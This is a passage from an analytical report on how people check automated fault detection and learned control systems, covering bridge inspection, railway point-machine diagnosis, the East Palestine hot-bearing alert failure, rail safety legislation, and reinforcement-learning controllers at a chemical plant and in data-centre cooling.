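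Independent opinions can still be useful when errors differ from person to person. FHWA asked 22 teams to map the places where layers of concrete had separated inside a bridge deck, which they did mainly by dragging a chain over it and listening. About 19% of the deck was damaged, but only five teams gave a figure within five percentage points of that. FHWA then laid the maps on top of one another:

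| Areas marked by | Share of the deck |
|---|---|
| At least one team | 69% |
| At least three teams | 40% |
| At least five teams | 21% |

The areas that at least five teams had marked matched the real damage fairly well in size and position. But FHWA could see that five was a good threshold because it already knew where the damage was. Someone who chose three would have condemned twice as much concrete as necessary. The task was also harder because the teams could not mark the deck and had to draw on plain paper.

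### Recent studies with few real reviewers

Research published in 2025 and 2026 often describes people correcting software but seldom measures how well they do it. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns scanned factory troubleshooting flowcharts into a form that other software can search. A maintenance expert is supposed to correct the result. The software is designed to avoid reporting false connections, and about 86% of the connections it reports are right, but it finds only 55% of those in the charts.

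*FlowExtract* defends this choice with research on automation bias, arguing that reviewers notice a missing item more easily than a plausible wrong one. That is reasonable for a flowchart, because the reviewer can see the original diagram and spot an arrow that the software left out. It would be a bad rule for crack detection, because when the software misses a crack, the analyst has no mark to check and must search a great deal of data to find it. The people in Bertović's second experiment also removed false alarms very effectively. *FlowExtract* tests the software but not the reviewers, so it does not show which kind of error they handle better.

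*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) examines which cases a reviewer should see first. The software stores examples of normal products and flags any image that looks too different from them. When a reviewer says that a flagged product is normal, the software adds parts of that image to its examples. When the software started with only ten images of normal products, these corrections closed about two-thirds of the gap between it and a fully trained version in a typical product category.

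Showing the reviewer the most uncertain images first worked no better than a random order in any of the 15 categories. However, the reviewer was a computer simulation that always gave the right answer. The simulation also chose only images that the software had misjudged, which a factory could not do without already knowing the answers. With only errors in the pool and enough reviews to get through them, the order could hardly matter. It might matter a lot in a factory, where the software would judge most images correctly.

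Almost all the improvement in this study came from correcting false alarms, and correcting missed defects had almost no effect. A reviewer could therefore spend months giving feedback to such a system and greatly reduce its false alarms without making it better at recognising the defects it misses. If a tired reviewer calls a real defect normal, the software may accept similar defects in future. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken labels would do the most damage when the software has few examples, and they leave trials with real experts for later.

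### Four ways to improve human checking

Bertović recommends that a second inspector not know the first one's findings. With software, the same idea means that people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Her two ultrasonic experiments offer some indirect support. People who measured the signals from scratch got five or six sizes wrong, while those who checked a report with eight wrong sizes got about eight wrong. Seeing the reported sizes may have biased their own measurements. But she did not design the experiments for this comparison, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

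When reviewers judge the data before seeing the software's findings, the operator also loses most of the time the software saves, because the reviewers have to search all of it. This approach makes most sense for a random share of the work, or for a few decisions where a miss would be disastrous.

Planting artificial defects makes defects less rare. If one image in 1,000 has a real defect, adding 50 artificial ones means that about one image in 20 has a defect. This should make inspectors less reluctant to report defects, provided that the artificial ones look real. Otherwise, inspectors may just learn to spot the fakes. The feedback that planted defects make possible has better support, since feedback reduced the loss of effort in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

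Defects planted unannounced in ordinary work also measure performance more accurately than an announced test does. Bertović describes a study in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that they would normally finish much faster, because they feared that their superiors would judge them. They returned to roughly their usual pace after the researchers promised anonymity. Unannounced defects avoid much of this problem, although managers who punish every miss would soon bring it back.

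Planting only a few defects gives a rough estimate of the detection rate. If an analyst finds 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 99%. Experimenters also have to know exactly what they planted. Bertović meant to put nine mistakes in her partner's report and found out only afterwards that it contained 13, because some of the reference measurements were wrong.

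The evidence for limiting inspectors' workload is fairly weak. In the Purdue study, the chance of finding a crack rose by about 0.06 percentage points with each extra minute of inspection, so an extra hour would add about four points. Even this small gain may reflect differences between slower and faster inspectors rather than the time itself. FHWA found that thoroughness and time spent had some relation to success in close-up inspections. Neither study assigned different workloads to similar inspectors, which would be the proper test. A limit still seems sensible given the overstretched track inspector at Joplin, but these results are no basis for choosing a number.

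Experiments with people at work give better evidence for explanations. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), employees of an electronics factory looked for defects in product images with the help of software. Some saw only the software's assessment, while others also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the assessment. The employees with heat maps made more accurate decisions, and radiologists examining chest X-rays in a second experiment also did better with them.

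A heat map lets the inspector check one place instead of a whole image, and if the colour falls on a harmless reflection, the inspector has a good reason to overrule the software. However, the experiment compared software with and without heat maps, so it does not show how either group would have done without software. Heat maps also cannot reveal a crack that the software does not react to, and a clean-looking map could even reassure the inspector.

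### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Many companies would like software to decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is wrong.

*Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that detects problems in railway point machines, which move the rails that switch a train from one track to another. Researchers at the manufacturer Alstom trained the network on the electrical power that a machine's motor draws during each movement. The network classifies each movement as normal or as showing one of several problems, such as an obstacle, friction or a power supply fault.

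To express doubt, the researchers use conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. A simple version works as follows (the study uses a variant that adds up the probabilities of the likeliest answers):

1. Set aside some movements whose true condition is known, and do not train the network on them.
2. For each of these, calculate a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the true answer. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
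3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 5%. With *n* movements set aside, put the scores in order and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new movement, keep every answer whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

For one type of point machine, the study had about 111 movements for this purpose. The position is 112 × 0.95 = 106.4, which rounds up to 107, so *q* is the 107th smallest score. Suppose *q* is 0.80, so every answer with a probability of at least 20% stays in the set. If the network gives 60% to friction, 37% to the power supply and 3% to an obstacle, the set contains friction and the power supply, and a technician should check both. If it gives 98% to "normal", the set contains only "normal" and no check is needed.

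The method comes with a mathematical guarantee:

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the network's own probabilities are poor, because a poor network gets larger sets. But it is an average over all movements, and most movements are normal. The following invented figures, for 10,000 movements of which 50 show a fault, satisfy a 5% limit easily:

| The software's set | Normal movements | Faulty movements | Who looks |
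|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" only | 9,700 | 10 | Nobody |
| Several answers, including the true one | 240 | 15 | A reviewer |
| One fault only | 10 | 25 | A repair crew |

If the 25 fault labels are all correct, the true answer is missing from the set in 20 cases, an error rate of 0.2%. But ten faults, a fifth of the total, are in the top row, and the software never sends them to a reviewer. Even a reviewer who judges all 255 uncertain cases perfectly can't find them. Software that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee, with an error rate of 0.5%.

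Engineers can instead calculate a separate *q* for each condition, so that the 5% limit applies, for example, to friction faults on their own. This is an improvement, but a useful limit of 5% requires at least 19 known examples of each fault, and railways have few examples of rare faults.

The guarantee also holds only if new movements resemble the ones set aside. In the Alstom study, those came from a laboratory test bench, where researchers created faults deliberately and only about a third of one machine's movements were normal. On a working metro, the software flagged 178 of 58,407 movements, or 0.3%. A 5% error rate from the test bench does not apply to such a different mix of normal and faulty movements.

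The guarantee also does not give the odds for a single repair. Ci and colleagues explain that the confidence level describes how often the sets are right over many predictions. They suggest that maintainers might see 60% confidence in friction and 40% in the power supply. These figures look like probabilities, but a technician would be mistaken to read the 60% as the chance that this particular motor has a friction fault.

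Experts confirmed all 178 flagged movements as genuine anomalies, and another 21 on a second railway. This is strong evidence of high precision, although the paper does not mention hiding the software's classification from the experts, who may have been inclined to agree with it. Nobody checked the remaining 71,000 or so movements. The abstract's claim of "negligible false negatives" is based on test-bench results. A note on the second railway includes the caveat that "we cannot know if an anomaly exists that we are not detecting".

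Checking a random sample of the movements that the software classified as normal would put some upper limit on the number of anomalies it missed. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, if 300 checks found no anomalies, there could still be up to about 700 among the 71,000 movements. Failures in service could reveal more, though only after they had stopped trains. Whenever a point machine breaks down, engineers could look back at how the software had classified its last few hundred movements. If it had classified them all as normal with high confidence, they would have an example of the kind of mistake that never reaches a reviewer.

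## The East Palestine derailment: an overheating bearing and a review desk

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train in Ohio overheated until the end of its axle burned off. Thirty-eight cars derailed at East Palestine, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. The wreck caught fire, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days.

A trackside detector had picked up unusual heat in the bearing 41 minutes earlier and sent an alert to an analyst, but nobody acted on it. The detectors used fixed rules, not machine learning. The same problem would arise with a learned model that sends its warnings to a person, because the warning time was shorter than the time the company allowed for review.

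### How a hot-bearing detector works

A bearing lets an axle turn with little friction. When its internal parts start to rub, the heat breaks down the lubricant, which causes more friction, and eventually the bearing seizes. The end of the axle then overheats and fails, and the car loses its support.

As a train passes a hot-bearing detector, infrared sensors read the temperature of the bearing at each end of every axle. Railroads express the reading as degrees above the air temperature. A healthy bearing is typically 20 to 25°F above it, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024), which also sets out the rules that Norfolk Southern used at the time:

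| What the detectors found | Who received the alert | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F above the air | Train crew and desk | The crew stopped at once and inspected |
| More than 170°F, up to 200°F | Desk only | The analyst decided |
| 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Desk only | The analyst decided |
| A rising trend over several detectors (code 853) | Desk only | The analyst told the crew, and somebody inspected the car |
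| A sudden rise at one detector (code 953) | Desk only | The analyst monitored the bearing and told the crew, but nobody had to inspect it |

If a bearing reading was above 200°F, the crew stopped the train before investigating. Below that, the train kept going until a person intervened, so the desk analyst was a human in the loop. The rules set no deadline for responding to either coded alert, and if the analyst missed one, there was no procedure for passing it to someone else.

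### From Sebring to East Palestine

The train passed 39 detectors on its journey. The last three took these readings of the bearing that failed:

| Time | Place | Miles since the last detector | Degrees above the air | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:37 or 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | – | 38°F | None |
| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 10.8 | 103°F | Code 953, to the desk |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 19.2 | 253°F | Critical alarm, to the crew and the desk |

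The earlier time for Sebring comes from the NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*, an illustrated companion to the board's final report. The later time comes from the Federal Railroad Administration and fits the train's speed better, since 10.8 miles at 32 mph takes about 20 minutes.

At Salem, a security camera beside the track filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing. Another camera in New Waterford filmed it glowing at 8:46. Norfolk Southern did not own the cameras and could not see the footage.

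The reading at Salem was only about half the critical limit. The bearing at the other end of the axle was 20°F above the air temperature at both Sebring and East Palestine. If it was similar at Salem, the difference between the two bearings was about 83°F, also below the limit. Only the rule for sudden rises caught the fault.

That alert went to a single analyst, who was working a 12-hour shift from home and monitoring alerts from the company's entire network. He was dealing with critical alarms on three other trains and did not notice it.

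The East Palestine detector recorded the critical temperature at 8:52:45. The crew heard the alarm 34 seconds later, when the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. By 8:54:23 the train had derailed and its emergency brakes had come on. Automatic braking could therefore have gained at most about half a minute.

Investigators later tested the detectors at all three places and found that they worked as designed. The failure was in how the company responded to an accurate reading, so better calibration would not have helped.

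### Thirty-nine minutes for a review

The train was travelling at 32 mph at Salem and 44 mph at East Palestine. The 19.2 miles to the next detector would take 36 minutes at the first speed and 26 minutes at the second. The journey took 39 minutes by the recorded times, so the train must have gone slower than 32 mph for part of the way.

An analyst can read one alert and radio one crew within 39 minutes, but that is little time if he has other urgent work. If he had spent ten minutes on each of the three critical alarms and then ten on the Salem alert, he would have finished after 40 minutes, when the train had already passed the East Palestine detector. These durations are hypothetical, since neither investigation gives a typical review time.

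A faster review might not have changed the outcome. According to the NTSB, the analyst said that if he had seen the alert in time, he would have followed the company's rules and watched for alerts from later detectors. Under those rules, reviewing the alert largely meant waiting for another reading. The next detector was at East Palestine, and its reading came too late.

The two agencies differ on how much staffing mattered. The Federal Railroad Administration lists the single-analyst desk as a possible contributing factor, while the NTSB says that noticing the alert would not have prevented the derailment. The NTSB's account seems more convincing if the analyst would have done what he said he would have done. However, the written procedure also called for him to talk to the crew, and a crew that knew about the bearing might have chosen to stop. A second analyst would have made that conversation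 more likely without making a stop compulsory.

### Why the surface was cooler than the inside

A detector measures the temperature of the outside of a bearing, but the heat starts inside. The NTSB says a detector may take 30 to 60 minutes to sense that a bearing has heated up internally, about as long as the train took to travel between the last two detectors. A bearing that was already on fire could therefore register only 103°F above the air temperature.

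A limit on the surface temperature therefore responds partly to how hot the bearing was some time ago. A fast rise is more informative, because it suggests that the inside is much hotter than the surface. If the surface warms at a rate proportional to the difference between the two, a rough correction is:

inside temperature ≈ reading + lag × (rise since the last detector ÷ minutes since the last detector)

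With a lag of 45 minutes and the later time for Sebring, the estimate at Salem is 103 + 45 × (65 ÷ 26), or about 215°F above the air. The earlier Sebring time gives about 184°F. Both are probably too low, because the bearing was burning and much of the rise may have come just before Salem. This calculation simplifies the physics and would need testing on real bearings before anyone used it. Even so, its estimate for Salem is well above those for the earlier readings. The largest previous rise between two detectors, 16°F over 35 minutes between Twinsburg and Rootstown, gives an estimate of only about 64°F.

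A learned model could combine the temperature rise with the train's speed, the weather and the temperatures of neighbouring bearings, but it could not detect heat that had not reached the surface. The nine readings before Salem ranged from 21 to 44°F above the air temperature, and the highest came first, more than six hours before the derailment. Seven of the nine were above the typical range for a healthy bearing, so in hindsight the bearing may have been deteriorating all afternoon. To treat that pattern as a warning, engineers would need to know how many healthy bearings also run 40°F above the air temperature.

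Acoustic detectors, which pick up the noise of a flaw inside the bearing, might provide earlier evidence, but the Federal Railroad Administration describes them as a newer technology that railroads have installed in only a few places. Even a much better prediction would have achieved little if the software had sent it to the same busy desk with the same instruction to monitor.

### Which changes would have stopped the train

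Several changes sound like obvious remedies, but some of them would have made no difference to this train:

| Change | Effect on this train | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stop above 170°F instead of 200°F | None | Extra stops for sound bearings between the two limits |
| Stop above 100°F | A stop at Salem, by a margin of 3°F | Probably many more stops |
| Detectors 15 miles apart on average | None | More readings, so more chances of a false alarm |
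| An extra detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine | Uncertain | A small increase on this line |
| A second analyst under the same rules | Probably none | Little or none |
| An automatic order to stop after a sudden rise | A stop at Salem | One stop for every such alert on a sound bearing |

After the accident, the six biggest railroads promised to space their detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop trains whenever a bearing measured more than 170°F above the air temperature. According to Fortune (2024), neither measure seems likely to have changed the outcome. The mileposts show that the gaps between the last three detectors, 10.8 and 19.2 miles, already averaged 15 miles. A railroad can meet that average and still leave some gaps long enough for a bearing to burn off between detectors.

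A maximum distance between detectors would be a stronger rule. The train, at its average speed after Salem, would have reached a detector halfway to East Palestine at about 8:33, 21 minutes before it derailed. The reading there would have been about 178°F if it rose by the same number of degrees each minute between the two towns, or about 161°F if it rose by a constant percentage. An extra detector might therefore have stopped the train under the new 170°F limit, but probably not under the old 200°F limit.

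Placing detectors closer together cannot catch every failure. The NTSB warns that a bearing can go from below the alarm temperature to seized in less than a minute. A train at 50 mph travels less than a mile in that time, so catching such a failure would require a sensor on the car.

The most direct remedy was to require a stop whenever the existing rule for sudden temperature rises triggered an alert. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing if the alert had required them to stop and inspect. A stop at Salem would have come about 40 minutes before the derailment and would not have depended on how busy the analyst was. The detector's radio could have given the order, as it already did for critical alarms. After the Joplin derailment, the NTSB made a similar recommendation for severe jolts from the track.

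The main objection is the number of unnecessary stops. Freight cars normally have eight bearings each, so this train's 149 cars had about 1,190. If all of them passed all 39 detectors, the system took about 46,000 readings on one trip. If one reading in 100,000 were a false alarm, a train like this would stop unnecessarily on nearly every second trip.

The break-even rule for pipeline digs also works here. The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment* gives the railroad's estimate of about $6.1 million in equipment and track damage when nine cars derailed at New Castle, Pennsylvania, in May 2023, with no reported injuries. Assuming an unnecessary stop costs $5,000, preventing one such derailment would pay for about 1,200 unnecessary stops. At the false alarm rate above, a railroad would make that many in about 2,600 trips. Overheated bearings almost certainly derail far fewer than one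 train in 2,600, so the alarm rule would need a much lower false alarm rate to pay for itself on ordinary derailments. A disaster like East Palestine costs far more and would justify more stops, particularly for trains carrying hazardous materials.

The Federal Railroad Administration does not report how often the alert for sudden temperature rises occurred or how many of the flagged bearings proved sound. Norfolk Southern could estimate both from its alert records if crews inspected every flagged bearing for a few months. Until then, requiring trains with hazardous cargo to stop for this alert would be a reasonable precaution. Inspecting the bearing at each stop would also provide some of the missing data.

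Lowering the limit for every bearing is a cruder remedy. A 100°F limit would have caught this bearing by only 3°F and would have missed one that heated slightly more slowly. The rule for sudden rises compares a bearing with its own earlier readings, so it can catch one that is heating quickly before it gets very hot.

Better staffing could reduce the time lost when an automatic stop is triggered by a false alarm. An analyst could review the alert while the train was slowing down and release the train if the reading was plainly a sensor fault. A delay in the review would then hold up the train for some time, whereas under the old arrangement it allowed a train with a burning bearing to keep moving.

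### The Railway Safety Act in 2026

Federal law set no standards for these detectors at the time, so the railroads decided where to put them and when they should trigger an alarm. Industry research had suggested a spacing of 15 miles, but the Fortune report says that the NTSB called for more research and for federal rules.

The Railway Safety Act would introduce such rules. Senators from both parties reintroduced it in February 2026, and *US Senators revive rail safety bill after toxic derailment* (2026) reports that it would require detectors every 15 miles on average, instead of the current 25. This would add about two-thirds more detectors and, if the alarm limits stayed the same, about two-thirds more false alarms. The bill would also stop railroads from limiting inspection time and require each freight car to be inspected at least every five years. These inspections might find a worn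 bearing but would rarely coincide with the hour or so in which one overheats.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who supports the bill, said it would require technology that could have prevented the derailment. The spacing provision alone does not justify that claim, because the stretch before East Palestine already met the average. MAHA Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, lists new federal standards for trackside detectors among its provisions. The group also wrongly says that the sensors failed to flag the bearing. The Salem detector flagged it, but the company's rules let the train continue. Federal standards would address that problem if they specified what a railroad must do after each kind of alert, and how quickly.

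Supporters also point to the wider safety record. Greg Regan, who leads a federation of transport unions, said there had been more than 3,100 derailments since East Palestine. But Ian Jefferies, president of the Association of American Railroads, told FreightWaves that 2025 was the industry's safest year by several measures, with record lows in derailments and in accidents caused by equipment. Both statements can be true, and neither shows how many derailments better bearing detection would prevent.

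Jefferies argues that rail rules should be based on data and address the actual causes of accidents, and that much of the bill would raise costs with no proven safety benefit. This criticism is fair for a rule on average spacing but much weaker for a rule on responding to alerts, because the federal investigation identified the lack of a mandatory inspection as a possible cause.

In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to add most of the bill's provisions to a five-year transport funding package, a move President Trump had backed. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, opposed it because he said it would cost Americans billions, and he objected in particular to requiring two crew members on freight trains. In The MAHA Report's *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle*, he notes that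 three people were in the cab at East Palestine. That is a good point about crew size, but it isn't relevant to the detector provisions, which the amendment's sponsor, Troy Nehls, said would require better detection technology and additional sensors near populated areas.

The committee approved the whole package by 62 votes to 2, but the rail provisions still needed the support of the full House and the Senate. In July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's environment and public works committee, said she was leaning against attaching those provisions to any temporary extension of the existing transport law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*).

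## Plants run by learned controllers between maintenance shutdowns

In most of the cases so far, software reports a possible fault and a person decides what to do. At a few plants, software that has learned from data now adjusts the equipment itself, every few minutes, for months at a time. Nobody approves each action, so people must do much of the checking before the software takes control and again when the plant stops for maintenance.

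Two of the best-known examples of learned control are a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant and the cooling systems of Google's data centres. The developers describe both controllers as using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best on a measure such as energy use.

### Two valves on a distillation column

The column, in Yokkaichi, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. The column has to separate substances that boil at similar temperatures while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature can disrupt the separation. The plant's conventional controllers could not manage this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How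 ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa.

Yokogawa trained its controller on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then tested the controller on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and on live data. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, day and night, they would have had about 17,500 to check.

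The software controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the products met their standards and that people basically only had to monitor the process. The plant kept its emergency shutdown and fire protection systems and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The companies had also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

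The 35-day run without a takeover is a short record. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule used for lead pipes, it is consistent with a controller that needs a takeover as often as once every 12 days. An ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the system had by then run for more than four years without model-related problems. That is much better evidence, but it is still consistent with a serious problem about every 16 months.

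ENEOS officially adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. The figure is the companies' own and covers only the steam that maintains the liquid level in the column.

Operators could stop the AI at any time, but some were unsure whether they should. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could turn it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. He attributes the calls to early nerves, but phoning for permission delays the stop. A plant should tell its operators that they may stop the software without asking and won't be blamed if the stop proves unnecessary.

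### The restart after maintenance

After the trial, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance, and crews made some modifications. Yokogawa has given two conflicting accounts of the restart. In its 2023 announcement, it says that "the same AI control model could remain in use" and lists this among the benefits of the system. In its customer story, it says that a "new version" with even higher stability, which it had modified using data from the plant, began operating in April 2022.

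Both accounts may be true if the old model would have worked but the engineers preferred an improved one, but they support different conclusions. If the old model ran the modified plant unchanged, it tolerated the modifications. If engineers had just revised it, the following year's results describe the revised model and don't show how the original would have performed. The customer story seems more reliable on this point because it gives a date for the change and explains what information went into it. It would therefore be unwise to cite Yokkaichi as proof that a learned controller can go through a maintenance shutdown without revision.

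The staff are now building another version of the model, which they hope will hold the liquid level within 2% of its target instead of 5%. They say they can go straight back to the current model if the new one fails. This is a good precaution, but only while the column stays in the condition that suits the current model, so both versions would need testing after the next shutdown.

### Google's move from advice to control

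Google began with software that only made recommendations, and data centre managers decided whether to carry them out. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% in the cooling systems during this stage. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

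*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that changes a data centre's cooling settings itself. An earlier system recommended settings, but operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes, the newer system's neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible settings would affect energy use. The software discards settings with uncertain results and those that break the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen settings against its own limits before carrying them out.

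If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to conventional rules at any time. Google thus moved from keeping a human in the loop to having humans supervise the system.

The savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. These are also Google's own figures, measured against the data centres' past performance, so other improvements could account for part of the gain. Google kept the software within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

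*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. The later building trials used an algorithm that its developers call reinforcement learning and describe as similar to Google's. The name makes little difference to safety, because in either case the software acts on a learned model's predictions and people need to know what happens when those predictions are wrong.

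### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides much better evidence about savings. The researchers tested a learned controller at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, it alternated daily with a conventional rule-based controller for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the other site. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was running close to capacity.

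Every five minutes, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which satisfy 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and 24 measured quantities, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes. The software keeps a combination only if, for each quantity with an upper limit *u*,

μ + σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.7°F. The software accepts the combination if σ is 0.2, because μ + σ is 44.9, but rejects it if σ is 0.5, because μ + σ is 45.2.

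This margin is sensible, but it protects only against errors on which the networks disagree. All ten learn from the same sensors, so a faulty sensor can cause the same error in all of them, much as four pressure transmitters can drift together.

In about 5% of its decisions, or 14 a day, the software deliberately tries something promising but uncertain to learn from the result. That is acceptable when a mistake makes a shop slightly too warm, but it would be hard to justify on a column full of flammable hydrocarbons. Yokogawa's controller did its initial trial and error on a simulator.

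Luo and colleagues report that early versions of their model ignored the settings and predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather. The old controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the model could score well on past data without learning how they affected energy use. The researchers discovered this by testing the model on questions with known answers, such as whether running too many chillers under a light load wastes energy. These tests became their main basis for deciding whether to release a new version.

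At times the limits contradicted one another and left the software with no permitted action. Some sensors stuck at one value or jumped suddenly. The software needed hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because that decision required looking two hours ahead. It broke the limits on measured quantities about as often as the conventional controller, partly because some limits were too tight for either to meet.

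The conventional controller took over automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could not produce an action. Google's team and Trane, which provided the building controls, could also switch the AI off manually, and it stayed off until Trane switched it back on. This follows the principle that a person should lift a protection, even if software can impose it. The paper does not report how often the conventional controller took over, which would have been a useful measure of reliability.

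### The layer that must not depend on the model

These plants protect themselves in layers, and some of the layers are less independent than they look:

| Layer | What it does | Does it depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Chooses a valve position or temperature setting | Yes |
| Limits on predicted results | Reject settings that the model expects to cause trouble | Yes |
| Fixed limits on commands | Reject settings outside a permitted range | No |
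| Conventional controller | Takes over if the AI breaks a limit or fails | No, but it may use the same sensors |
| Safety shutdown | Stops the process at a dangerous level, pressure or temperature | It must not |
| Human supervision | An operator watches and can stop the AI or the plant | No, but the operator may see the same false readings |

Suppose the level sensor on a distillation column sticks at 50% while the liquid keeps rising. The learned controller receives a normal reading and does not adjust the valves. The valve positions are within the permitted range, so the fixed limits do not reject them. The conventional controller and the operator would get the same false reading. Only a safety shutdown with its own level sensor would stop the process.

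The safety shutdown needs its own sensors, logic and means of closing a valve or cutting off the heat. The AI must not be able to change the shutdown's limits or switch it off. At Yokkaichi, the ENEOS manager said, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Whether an operator can help depends on the time available. If the shutdown limit is 80% and the level rises from 50% by one percentage point a minute, the operator has 30 minutes to notice and respond. At ten points a minute, the operator has only three minutes, and the shutdown should trigger automatically.

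The conventional controller also has to be able to do the job. It was known to be capable in the building trials, where it ran the cooling every other day. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation had never been able to control the two valves, so if the AI is turned off, operators must adjust them by hand again. After four years of automatic control, some operators may have had little practice.

### Why repaired equipment may not match the model

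A learned controller adapts to the equipment as it was when its training data were recorded, including its faults. Luo and colleagues explain that scale, dirt and corrosion gradually make a chiller less efficient over months or years. When a crew cleans it, its efficiency jumps. A model trained on the dirty chiller may then keep sending work to another machine that is now the worse choice. This wastes energy and gives the model little new data from the clean chiller to correct its mistake.

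Recalibrating a sensor can cause a more serious mismatch. In one of the buildings, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F. The software learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

A correct repair could cause the controller to exceed a limit it had stayed within for months. Suppose a technician corrects the chiller's sensor during a shutdown. If the software still chooses 47°F, the water will come out at 47°F, two degrees above the limit. The researchers retrained their model every day on all the data it had collected, but after three months a single day of new readings would make up only 1% or 2% of the total, so the model might adjust slowly to the repair.

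The software's adjustment also depended on the main sensor being the accurate one. If that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was already at 47°F and the adjustment masked the problem. As with the nuclear transmitters, a technician has to check both sensors against a reliable standard to find out which is right.

A controller that constantly reads the level or temperature can correct for some changes in the equipment, which might explain why Yokogawa's engineers thought their model could handle the modifications at Yokkaichi. But whether it can correct for a change depends on the size of that change, so a plant should measure it before giving the software control again.

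### Using the shutdown to test the controller

A scheduled shutdown lets people inspect parts they cannot reach while the plant is running. During the shutdown, technicians should record each sensor's error before they correct it. If a level sensor was reading three points too high, engineers need to know this to interpret the data from the previous run and to decide whether those data are fit for training.

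During a shutdown, crews can compare the wear they find with what the model predicted. Suppose the model's predictions imply that a heat exchanger has lost 10% of its capacity, but the crew opens it and finds it almost clean. A drifting flow sensor may have caused the apparent loss by giving the model false readings to learn from. If the exchanger is clogged, the prediction was right, but cleaning the exchanger makes that part of the model out of date.

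Engineers can also replay recordings of past disturbances and compare the software's outputs with what experienced operators did. This is an easy way to find obviously bad responses, but it cannot show how the plant would have reacted to a different valve movement. The recordings also come from the plant as it was before the repairs.

The first days after a restart are a good time for operators to practise manual control. This maintains their skills and gives the plant fresh data on the repaired equipment. If the AI saves 40% of the steam used for level control, a manual day uses about two-thirds more of that steam than an automatic day. The extra use seems reasonable for a few days after each shutdown, because it keeps manual control available as a working fallback.

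Between shutdowns, a learned controller can run in "shadow mode". It receives live readings and chooses settings, but engineers record its choices and compare them with those of the existing control system instead of applying them. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tests for data centre cooling, proposes shadow mode as a later stage of the project, after tests on a small physical cooling system.

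If the model's predictions match the new measurements within a margin set in advance, the plant can keep the old version. If they don't, engineers should retrain it and test it again. In the last stage of testing, operators should enter its recommendations by hand. This stage may not need to last six months if the repair was minor, but it should include the conditions most likely to cause trouble, such as heavy rain at Yokkaichi.

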